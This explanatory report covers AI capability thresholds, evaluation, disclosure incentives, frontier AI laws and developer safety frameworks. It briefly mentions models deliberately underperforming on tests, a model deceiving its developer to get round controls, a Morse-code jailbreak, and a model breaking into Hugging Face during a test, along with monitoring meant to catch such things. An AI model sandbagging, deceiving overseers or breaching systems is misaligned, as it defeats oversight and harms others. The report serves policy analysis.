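# How capability disclosure interacts with safety thresholds and obligations for AI developers

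## What is a capability threshold, and what does a developer disclose?

A capability threshold is a stated level of ability at which the developer of an AI model takes on further safety duties. The ability is usually dangerous. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members build the most advanced ("frontier") models, gives the example of a system that can provide clear instructions for making a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. Once a model reaches the threshold, the developer has to add safeguards, such as stricter limits on what the model will answer or better protection against theft, or else hold the model back.

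*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a threshold as a simple decision rule under which anyone who exceeds a fixed value of some quantity comes under more scrutiny. For example, US law limits lead in children's products to 100 parts per million, and US banks with $250 billion or more in assets face closer supervision by the Federal Reserve. A laboratory can measure the lead in a toy and get much the same number whoever paid for the test. But nobody has an equally settled way to measure how far an AI model could help with a weapon or a cyberattack, and much of the evidence comes from tests that the developer runs on its own product.

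At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*). Companies set out such thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on what capabilities they test for and what they do when they find them. Some governments have added legal duties.

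### One model, from training to release

Suppose a company called Alder builds a model called Heron. (Both names and all figures for Heron below are fictional.) Before training starts, Alder knows roughly how much computation the run will use, because it has to budget for it, but it doesn't know what Heron will be able to do. During training, its engineers look for early signs by tracking Heron's scores on standard question sets and its log-perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts the next piece of text. A sudden improvement suggests that Heron needs a closer look.

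The company's testers then run capability evaluations, which are tests of what a model can do, here mostly in fields such as biology, hacking and automated AI research. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the usual methods. The least demanding is to compare Heron's scores with those of an older model that the company has already judged safe, which takes days. If Heron does better than the older model, the testers can look for a specific skill whose absence now stops most would-be attackers, such as the ability to guide a novice through laboratory work. That takes from a few days to a couple of weeks, or longer if the first results look worrying. The most demanding method is to simulate the threat. Novices attempt a harmless stand-in for the dangerous procedure, some with Heron's help and some without, and the testers measure the difference.

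Alder now has to classify Heron. If the evidence supports it, Alder can judge that the model is below the threshold, which is called a rule-out. If the evidence is too weak, Alder can treat Heron as above the threshold anyway, which is called a precautionary classification. Alder then installs the safeguards the classification requires, writes a system card (the report on capabilities, tests and safeguards that a developer publishes with a model) and releases Heron to customers. Real companies do not always follow this order, and some give trusted partners early access while the tests are still running.

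Most of what Alder stands to gain or lose depends on the classification. A rule-out might let it release Heron next week, while the opposite finding might require two months of work and leave it with a product that refuses more customer requests.

### Why a test shows only a lower bound

Suppose Alder's biology test has 100 questions about faults in laboratory procedures, and Alder sets the threshold at 60, about what a trained virologist would score. Heron gets 41 right when asked each question once. Many of its failures are refusals, because Alder trained it to decline such questions. The testers try a version without that training, and it scores 52. When they also give that version a search tool and several attempts at each question, it scores 63. Heron's score can therefore be well below the threshold or just above it, depending on how the testers run the test.

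Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's best performance through tools, prompts, extra training or more attempts. Because test results depend on elicitation, they give a lower bound on ability. A correct answer shows that Heron can answer the question, but Heron might also answer a question it failed if the testers used a different set-up. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) points out that an outsider with better tools, more computing power or different intuitions about the model can get a better result than the developer did.

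Tests can greatly understate what a model can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) cites work by METR, an organisation that tests frontier models, on certain agentic tasks, in which a model acts over many steps with some independence. The way testers elicited the model's abilities affected the results much more than the version of the model did. Testers can also miss an ability entirely. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that consistently gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code. Researchers discovered this only after the system's release.

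A score is a lower bound only on Heron's ability at the tested task, though, and only if the test is clean. A score can also be too high, for instance if the training data included the test questions. And even a high score doesn't establish that the model would cause harm in practice, because trial organisers give their volunteers a laboratory and materials that a real attacker would have to obtain.

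The Frontier Model Forum recommends, roughly, that developers elicit a model's capabilities as thoroughly as the relevant attackers could. This means testing a version of the model that seldom refuses, and treating the result as valid for a limited time, because outsiders keep finding better techniques after release. The standard is sensible, but a developer can use its terms without meeting it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined a framework that promised prompt engineering, fine-tuning (extra training) and software tools to avoid underestimating capability. The framework scored 50% on this point because the developer had not shown that its efforts would match those of the attackers it was worried about.

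Another response is to lower the threshold. Raman and colleagues want a safety buffer, which is a margin between the level that prompts a warning and the level regarded as dangerous. They want a wide buffer where the developer intends to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone can modify published weights and no one can recall them. For such models they suggest a threshold about halfway to human expert level. Alder's threshold would then be near 30, and Heron would have crossed it on the first plain attempt.

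*Restricting the Model* also recommends that the developer publish its result as a lower bound, along with the test conditions. For example, "at least 63, with search and several attempts" is much more informative than "41".

### Four kinds of threshold

A rule-maker can base a threshold on capability, but training compute, estimated risk and the size of the developer are also commonly discussed options.

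| Kind of threshold | What it measures well | What it measures badly |
|---|---|---|
| Compute: operations used in training (FLOP) | The scale of a training run, which the developer can estimate in advance | Ability that comes from elsewhere, such as better methods or more computation at the time of answering |
| Capability: performance at a dangerous task | Ability at the task in the test | Abilities nobody tested for, and the circumstances in which people will use the model |
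| Estimated risk: likelihood and severity of harm | In principle, the very thing the rule is meant to limit | At present, almost any AI risk, because the estimates are so unreliable |
| Developer size: revenue or spending | Which companies have the means to comply | The danger of any particular model |

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, propose a separate use for each model-based measure. Compute is a first filter to pick out models that deserve scrutiny, capability determines when a developer must add safeguards, and estimated risk helps the rule-maker decide where to set the capability threshold. Arnold, Bullock and colleagues, in *LawAI's Comments on the Draft Report*, also favour compute as the filter, with capability evaluations as its complement.

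Compute is an appealing basis for a threshold because it looks easy to count. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, calls it relatively straightforward to define, measure and verify. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, think this is becoming less true. It is unclear whether the count should include the computation used to produce artificial training data, or failed stretches of training that had to be restarted. A company that can decide what to include may be able to keep a model just under the threshold. They also give an example of what a compute threshold can miss. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, trained to reason at length before answering, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. The smaller model outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics, but it almost certainly fell below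 the 10^26 FLOP threshold in a California bill that the governor vetoed later that month.

Thresholds based on estimated risk work well in aviation, where US rules limit the probability of certain catastrophic failures to one in a billion per flight-hour and engineers have long experience of how aircraft fail. AI developers have no such record. Estimates that rest largely on judgement are also easy to skew, and Koessler and colleagues note the objection that risk thresholds may reward artificially low estimates.

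The sources disagree about using developer size as a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to any company that spends more than, for example, $1 billion a year on AI research and development. California already has a similar threshold for "large frontier developers", set at $500 million in annual revenue, according to the California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises against generic measures of company size. Headcount, for example, could miss OpenAI and Anthropic but include a huge firm in another industry that is only trying out AI. A threshold based on AI research spending addresses much of that objection, but not the report's other concern that a small company, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, may build a powerful model cheaply.

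According to the same report, a practical advantage of capability is that an outsider can check the developer's classification by repeating a test, whereas checking a compute figure may require seeing inside the data centre. But the outsider needs access to the model, and capability can't be measured until there is a model to test.

### Who hears about the result

Alder's testers could disclose the score of 63 to three groups of people, and telling one group does not mean telling the others.

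Within the company, the safety staff and the executives who decide on release need to see everything, including the transcripts, the failed attempts, and the tricks that raised the score. According to the Frontier Model Forum, most frontier developers keep their assessment teams separate from the teams that build the models, and some also separate the assessors from the final decision-makers. This separation is meant to reduce deadline pressure on the assessors, though they still work for the company.

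A developer can also disclose to a regulator. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers give training details only to governments, but share test results and evidence of dangerous capabilities also with independent experts and with other developers that submit reports. Confidential channels reduce a company's reluctance to disclose, since Alder can explain how it got to 63 without revealing Heron's design to competitors. They do less to address legal liability, so the paper also suggests safe harbours, which give legal protection to companies that report.

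The public and investors mostly see the system card and whatever else the company chooses to announce. They may interpret the same score in opposite ways. A biology score of 63 could alarm a journalist but please a shareholder, who takes it as a sign that Heron is good at science.

A company can be frank with a regulator and vague in public. It can also publish an honest system card that is wrong, if an engineer who knows how to get a score of 63 from Heron doesn't tell the safety staff.

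### Having, measuring and disclosing a capability

Once training ends, Heron has the ability to score 63, even if no one ever gives it the test. Alder measures that ability when its testers find it, and discloses it by telling someone outside the company. A rule can attach safety duties to the ability itself, to its measurement, or to its disclosure. Whichever of these brings a duty into force is the duty's trigger, and the choice of trigger changes Alder's incentives.

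Suppose first that Alder must install expensive safeguards once it reports a score above 60. Alder can test as thoroughly as it likes and learn that the score is 63. If no other rule requires it to report that score, it can lawfully stay silent and avoid paying for the safeguards.

If the duty instead begins when a test puts Heron above 60, whether or not Alder reports the result, Alder can no longer avoid the duty by keeping quiet. It can still avoid it without lying, either by stopping the test at 41 or by never running it. Kolt and colleagues warned in 2024 that a legal obligation to disclose safety test results may deter some developers from testing rigorously. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that if dangerous model properties trigger regulation, developers will have a perverse incentive to avoid investigating, analysing and disclosing them. Both predictions are based on incentives, not on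 a documented case of a developer skipping a test for this reason. Alder also has reasons to test properly, such as wanting to know what it is selling.

Finally, suppose that the duty begins when Heron has the ability, whatever Alder knows or says. In principle, this removes the reward for both ignorance and silence. But someone has to be able to discover the ability, such as a regulator with access to the model, an independent tester or, if things go badly, a customer who gets to 63 a month after release. If only Alder can check, this rule will work in practice much like the one triggered by measurement. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* draws on experience with an earlier AI policy in New York to warn that a rule may fail when the regulated company alone decides whether it is covered.

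A legislator can solve part of this problem by requiring every company above a set level of compute or revenue to test its models. Alder then cannot avoid the duty by choosing not to test. But it still decides how thoroughly to test, and effort largely explains the gap between 41 and 63. Do safety duties tied to capability discourage developers from finding out and disclosing what their models can do? If so, can outside testing or better-designed thresholds make it in a developer's interest to report honestly?

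## Which laws put heavier duties on developers of more capable models?

As of December 2026, four laws put special safety duties on developers of the most advanced AI models. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53 are in force. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on January 1, 2027.

A developer can usually work out which of these duties it has from how much computation it used and how much money it earns. Test results matter mainly in the EU's procedure for classifying models and in the safety framework that the state laws require the largest developers to write and follow.

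The United States has no federal equivalent. In *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, published by Reuters in mid-September, Merken and Scarcella (2026) reported that no single federal law is aimed at companies like OpenAI and Anthropic. They also found no broad duty to disclose alarming new capabilities that have not yet caused harm, although members of Congress had introduced bills. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 had required developers to notify the federal government when they trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, and to share their safety test results. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but all three state laws use the 10^26 figure.

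### How the EU classifies a model

The AI Act covers "general-purpose" models, which can do many different tasks, and adds duties for those with "systemic risk". These duties fall on the provider, usually the developer. *Article 51*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, puts a model in the systemic-risk class if it has "high-impact capabilities" or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

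*Recital 111*, one of the Act's explanatory paragraphs, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the ..." general-purpose models. The definition is relative, so the standard rises whenever a leading developer releases a more capable model. Because the definition refers to recorded capabilities, a leading developer that publishes high scores makes it a little easier for a rival to argue that its own model falls short of the standard.

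The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities would be difficult to apply to each new model, so the Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP in total has them unless its provider shows otherwise. *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026) cites a count by the research group Epoch AI of 33 such models from 12 developers by June 2025. The earliest was GPT-4, released in March 2023. GPT-4 no longer matches the most advanced models, so the compute threshold now covers models that the definition alone would exclude.

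The European Commission can change the threshold without a new act of parliament. Its *General purpose AI obligations under AI Act* page described the threshold as "currently under review" in May 2026. The figure was still 10^25 in the consolidated text of July 27, 2026, and Rijo gave the same figure in October.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the condition, or after it becomes known that the model will meet it, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* points out that companies set aside computing power for large training runs in advance, so they can know early that a model will meet the condition. Suppose that in March Alder, the fictional company from the previous section, commits 3 × 10^25 FLOP to training Heron. It then has two weeks to notify the Commission, which may be months before its testers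 ask Heron any questions about biology. If Alder doesn't notify the Commission and the Commission finds out, the Commission can still designate Heron as a systemic-risk model.

### How test results can change the EU classification

Alder can send arguments against the classification with its notification (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 52*). The Commission issued guidelines on this in July 2025. A provider must use the model's capabilities to show that it poses no systemic risk despite its compute, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

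Once a model is above the line, evidence about its capability can remove duties but not add them. Alder therefore gains nothing by refusing to test, since the duties would stay in place, but a low score could help it escape the classification. Heron's biology score ranged from 41 to 63 depending on how the testers ran the test, and a company that wants to escape the classification would rather submit the 41. The Act requires "sufficiently substantiated" arguments, so the Commission can reject a result from a half-hearted test, provided it can tell how hard the testers tried.

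Evidence about capability can also bring a model below 10^25 FLOP under the heavier rules. The Commission can designate such a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel, a group of independent experts. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the factors the Commission has to consider, which include the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the training data, the compute, benchmark results and the number of users. A small but capable model, such as o1-mini in the previous section, could be designated this way.

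Read literally, the Act also requires the provider of such a model to report it, because the duty to notify applies to any model with high-impact capabilities, and exceeding 10^25 FLOP is only one way of showing that a model has them. But a provider that never compares its model with the best ones may not know that it has anything to report. According to Mishcon de Reya's copy of the recital, people may also understand a model's full range of capabilities better after its release. Of everything in the four laws, this part comes closest to the problem in the previous section, where a developer can avoid a duty by not looking for the capabilities that would trigger it.

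### What the EU requires of systemic-risk models

Article 55 of the Act contains the extra duties. According to RGPD's *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, the provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model do harm. The provider must also assess and reduce systemic risks, track serious incidents and report them without undue delay, and protect the model against theft and tampering.

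The Act has no second tier that begins at a higher score, so the list of duties is the same for a model that barely enters the class and for the most capable model in the world. In practice, reducing the risks of a more dangerous model should take more work.

The Code of Practice for general-purpose models gives providers a way to show that they comply. It is voluntary, and its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. A company that signs this chapter commits to writing a safety framework with risk tiers defined by capability, and to sending the Commission's AI Office a report on each such model by the time it is released. The Code thus brings capability thresholds into the EU system, although each company proposes its own. *Article 55* on euaiact.com requires a provider that follows neither an approved code nor a European standard to show that it complies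 by other adequate means. It also requires the authorities to treat the information they receive, including trade secrets, as confidential. Alder might therefore be quite open with the AI Office about the score of 63 while the public learns much less.

Article 101 of the Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine providers for giving it misleading information or refusing it access to a model it wants to evaluate. Under the Act's original timetable, the duties for general-purpose models applied from August 2025 and the fines from August 2026.

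### What the three state laws have in common

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the enacted text, defines a frontier model as a broadly trained model that took more than 10^26 operations to train. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward). A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts a training run that it intends to be this large. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

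The New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which replaced the original text of the RAISE Act, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* define a frontier model in almost the same words. The definitions don't mention what the model can do. Their compute threshold is ten times higher than the EU's, so a model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but is not a frontier model in any of the three states.

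Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially changed model. The basic report contains the release date, supported languages, intended uses, any restrictions on use and ways to contact the company, but little about danger.

Large frontier developers must also publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they define capability thresholds, how they test models against them, and what safeguards they apply afterwards. Their transparency reports must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives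 expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user. Large developers must also send the state periodic summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

A developer below the revenue threshold can avoid the heavier duties however capable its model is. For example, if a company with $400 million in revenue trained a model above 10^26 FLOP and discovered that it was exceptionally good at virology, none of the three laws would require the company to publish a framework or its test results. It would still have to report incidents and avoid misleading statements, but the clauses on civil penalties name only large frontier developers. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged part of this gap, accepting that models from smaller companies may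 pose catastrophic risks in future and that the state may then need more legislation.

### What a developer must report, and how quickly

All frontier developers, large or not, have to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers four kinds of event:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to the model's weights, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
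- the developer loses control of the model, and death or injury results;
- the model deceives its developer in order to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

A high score on a dangerous-capability test is not a reportable incident, so Alder doesn't have to send anyone an incident report if Heron scores 63. Alder must summarize the result in its transparency report when it releases Heron.

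California gives developers 15 days to report an incident after discovering it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours after they know enough to reasonably believe an incident has happened. In all three states, the limit is 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

The laws also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. A statement is exempt if it was made in good faith and was reasonable in the circumstances. Alder would probably break the rule if it published 41 as the measure of Heron's ability and withheld its testers' result of 63. If the testers had stopped testing at 41 and sincerely believed the figure, Alder would have a much better defence, though a court might still ask whether it was reasonable to stop there.

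New York and Illinois also bar large frontier developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models' capabilities. According to The Paypers, New York has opened an online portal where developers including OpenAI and Anthropic must register by January 1, 2027. The National Law Review reports that New York's Attorney General announced a dedicated AI enforcement unit on November 17, 2026.

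Illinois's governor signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, and the state will be the first to require independent audits. The framework and audit duties begin in 2028, but the clause on transparency reports has no such delay, so it appears to apply from January 1, 2027. For a year, large developers in Illinois may have to summarise assessments made under a framework that the state doesn't yet require. In practice, they can use the framework they already publish for California.

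| | EU AI Act | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force | In force since January 2026 | Starts January 1, 2027 | Starts January 1, 2027; framework and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Trigger | High-impact capabilities (presumed above 10^25 FLOP) or Commission designation | More than 10^26 FLOP; further duties above $500 million in revenue | Same as California | Same as California |
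| Main safety duties | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, keep the model secure | Large developers write, publish and follow a framework | Same as California | Same as California, plus a yearly audit |
| What the government receives | Notification within two weeks; serious incident reports | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Same as California, plus a disclosure statement | Same as New York, plus the redacted audit report |
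| What the public receives | Little about capability | Framework; transparency report by the time of release | Same as California | Same as California, plus a summary and redacted copy of the audit |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | Without undue delay | 15 days, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if danger is imminent |
| Rule against false statements | Fines for misleading the Commission | Covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the framework | Same as California | Same as California |
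| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |

### Does a higher score bring stricter law?

Suppose Alder has $2 billion in annual revenue and trains Heron with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. All four laws would then cover Heron, regardless of its score.

The score can still change what Alder must do, because the state laws require a large developer to comply with its own framework. Suppose Alder has promised in its framework to apply stricter safeguards to any model that crosses its biology threshold of 60. If Heron scores 63, Alder is legally required to apply those safeguards. If Alder releases Heron without them, California can seek a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

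But Alder chose both the threshold of 60 and the test. Under the California text, a large developer must describe how it "approaches" thresholds, while in New York it must describe "in detail" how it "handles" them. None of the three laws sets a minimum standard for the threshold, so a framework with a threshold of 90 could satisfy the same wording. Alder can also change its framework later without the state's approval, though if the change is material, it must publish the modified framework and its reasons within 30 days.

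Now suppose that Alder finds a better training method and uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to build a version of Heron that is just as capable and just as dangerous. This version isn't a frontier model under any of the state laws. In Europe it is below the presumption threshold, so the heavier duties apply only if it matches the most advanced models or the Commission designates it.

Compute and revenue determine which developers have the main duties, so stronger measured capability brings stricter law only in a limited sense. Measured capability can bring a small model into the EU's heavier class or help a large one out of it, and in the three states it can trigger commitments a developer has already made.

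The review criteria in SB 53 suggest why legislators preferred compute and revenue. The law requires California's Department of Technology to review its definitions every year, starting by January 1, 2027. The department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how simple this is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. Revenue does well on all three criteria. Compute does fairly well, despite disputes over what to count. Test scores do worse because they require a finished model and access to it.

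### What this does to the incentive to report

A company well above the compute and revenue thresholds can't avoid the state laws by not knowing what its models can do. It has to publish a framework and summarise its risk assessments whatever the tests show. This answers part of Ball and Ramakrishnan's worry that developers will avoid investigating dangerous properties if those properties trigger regulation, because most of the requirements in these laws apply before anyone runs a test.

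Alder still has an incentive to avoid learning what Heron can do, but that incentive now affects how Alder writes its framework. Alder pays for stricter safeguards only if Heron scores above 60, so it benefits from a high threshold or an easy test. It also benefits from vague wording. If Alder promises to test every model with search tools, several attempts and no refusal training, then skipping one of these steps breaks the framework and therefore the law. If it promises only "appropriate testing", a violation is much harder to prove. A company that is frank about its methods therefore takes on more legal risk than one that is vague.

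How much this matters depends partly on the penalties. Alder has $2 billion in annual revenue, so California's maximum of $1 million per violation is 0.05% of its revenue. The EU's maximum is 3%, or about $60 million. Delaying a profitable release by a few weeks could easily cost Alder more than $1 million. But a public lawsuit over a broken safety promise could hurt Alder more than the penalty itself by damaging its reputation and sales.

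It also depends on how strictly officials read the frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for future policy. The state trusts companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, and government bodies check the companies' claims. This gives developers another reason for caution, since alarming results they publish could be used to argue for stricter rules later. According to the report, California still has to decide, among other things, how much detail frameworks should contain. New York has more room to tighten its rules, because the new office administering the RAISE Act can consider additional reporting requirements by regulation. If either state required specific thresholds and a full account of how testers elicited each result, vague wording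 would protect a developer much less.

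## What do developers' own policies require when a model reaches a threshold?

California can penalise a large developer that breaks its own published framework, so the consequences of an alarming test result depend partly on what the developer has promised. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all started with what Anthropic calls "if-then" commitments, in which a company promises to add certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain capability. OpenAI and Google DeepMind still use this structure, but Anthropic abandoned most of it in February 2026.

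It is unclear how many of these promises a state could enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic each have a second document written for legal compliance. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* says that the company's older safety policy may go beyond what the law requires and doesn't depend on legal compute thresholds. A company might argue that only the compliance document is legally binding.

### OpenAI's two thresholds

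OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. It addresses only severe harm, which OpenAI defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. In each field, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it significantly increases an existing danger and the "Critical" threshold if it creates a meaningful risk of a new kind of danger.

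| Field | High | What High requires | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Gives novices meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools of 2021 | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release | Enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the engineering or synthesis of a threat without human intervention |
| Cybersecurity | Automates whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or the discovery and use of significant software flaws | Security controls; safeguards against misuse before external release; safeguards against misalignment (a model acting against its developer's intentions) for large-scale internal use | Finds and exploits unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out new kinds of attack when given only a broad goal |
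| AI self-improvement | Helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher in 2024 a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Security controls | Fully automates AI research, shown by a superhuman research agent or by progress at five times the 2024 pace for several months |

The consequences of a High result vary by field. Suppose Alder, the fictional company from the earlier sections, had OpenAI's policy, and Heron's biology score of 63 counted as High. Alder would have to protect the model against theft and install safeguards against misuse before release. These measures would delay the release and lead to more refusals. A High result in self-improvement would require only the protection against theft, so Alder would have a stronger commercial reason to avoid a High result in biology than in self-improvement.

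The requirement at the Critical threshold is the same in all three fields. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. It must also have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during any further development, whether or not it plans to release the model.

The halt is a strict rule, but OpenAI writes the standard for ending it. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI said in the framework that it expected to update the document again before any of its models reached that level.

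### Who decides at OpenAI

Every model the framework covers first goes through automated tests. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a score that OpenAI sets in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability threshold. The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of leaders from across OpenAI. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deeper investigation, such as a laboratory study or tests by outsiders.

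If the automated scores are all below the indicative thresholds, the group may rule the model out and recommend no further action. If a score is above its threshold, the group decides by making a "holistic judgment" on all the evidence, including how reliable the test was.

This makes sense if the tests are thorough, and OpenAI sets a demanding standard for them. Testers are supposed to use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available tools, and to treat the result as a lower bound on the model's ability. If a model might be underperforming on purpose, OpenAI says it will either work around this or assume a cautiously high estimate of its ability.

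OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only makes recommendations. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive designates, makes the final decision and can do so without the group. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members to one-year terms. The board's safety committee can review decisions, and the board can reverse them. The people who classify a model are therefore appointed by the people who would have to explain a delayed release to investors, and the board is the main check on this.

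### The rewrite announced in August 2026

OpenAI announced on August 7, 2026, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in its unreleased model Astra. By September 1, it had classified Astra as Critical, according to its *Path to Astra*. It decided to change the framework between the two announcements.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company needs a broader approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". OpenAI wants monitoring, security and evidence of good behaviour throughout training, when a model may already be able to do damage.

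Part of the reason was an attack in July, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company was not monitoring the model because it had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Any policy that adds safeguards only after the developer has recognised a capability has this weakness, because a developer that underestimates its model will not have the safeguards in place when they are needed.

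OpenAI now requires monitoring during reinforcement learning and evaluation of any model that uses tools and is at least as capable as Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. The company estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. The new rule still depends on a capability threshold, but a lower one, so OpenAI is less likely to miss a dangerous model by slightly underestimating its capability.

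In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before external release. It also mentioned "safety cases", structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of the framework by December, so the April 2025 definitions of High and Critical still apply alongside these newer practices.

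### Google DeepMind's early warnings

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the developer takes countermeasures. These levels cover help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and the acceleration or automation of AI research. The company also takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control.

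Google DeepMind added a level for manipulation in 2025, the same year OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would instead deal with persuasion by restricting political campaigning and lobbying in its terms of service and by monitoring use. A model exceptionally good at manipulating people could therefore reach a threshold at Google DeepMind but not at OpenAI.

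Google DeepMind periodically tests its models with "early warning evaluations". Each has an alert threshold, which should be far enough below the critical level that a model under the threshold in one round of tests will not reach the critical level before the next. When a model reaches the alert threshold, the company assesses how close it is to the critical level and prepares a response. If the model has reached a critical level for misuse, an internal governance body must approve a safety case before general release.

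This is a form of the safety buffer from the first section, and it works only if the company can predict how fast a capability will grow. Anthropic's first policy mentioned a similar sixfold buffer, so that tests would give a warning while a model was still well short of the threshold in scale. In notes from October 2024 on its policy page, Anthropic (2026) admits that its tests in one field were not designed to establish this buffer and that its techniques could not predict a buffer with confidence. Google DeepMind faces the same difficulty, although frequent testing reduces the amount of growth it has to predict.

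### Anthropic's old rule

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which took effect in May 2025, allowed the company to release a model if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. If a model had passed a threshold, Anthropic could release it only after installing the required safeguards and carrying out a follow-up assessment. Anthropic called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level, or ASL. ASL-3, for example, included stronger protection against theft and filters that block dangerous questions and answers about biology.

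If Anthropic couldn't install the safeguards immediately, it had to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in the meantime. A missing safeguard therefore didn't always delay a release. Suppose Alder had this policy and needed two months to build its biology filters. It could wait, or release Heron earlier if a temporary measure, such as blocking all questions about virology, made the risk acceptable.

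The rule also reduced the benefit of not knowing a model's capabilities. To release a model without new safeguards, Anthropic had to judge that it was well below the threshold. Under this rule, Alder could not avoid new safeguards by stopping its tests at 41 and calling the result inconclusive, because an inconclusive result would not show that Heron was well below 60. Alder might still convince itself that 41 was accurate, but it would have to defend that figure.

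### What version 3 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's announcement of the new policy, divides the old commitments into two lists. The first contains what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what other companies do. The second matches capabilities to the safeguards Anthropic thinks the whole industry should adopt. Most of the stricter if-then rules are now recommendations in the second list.

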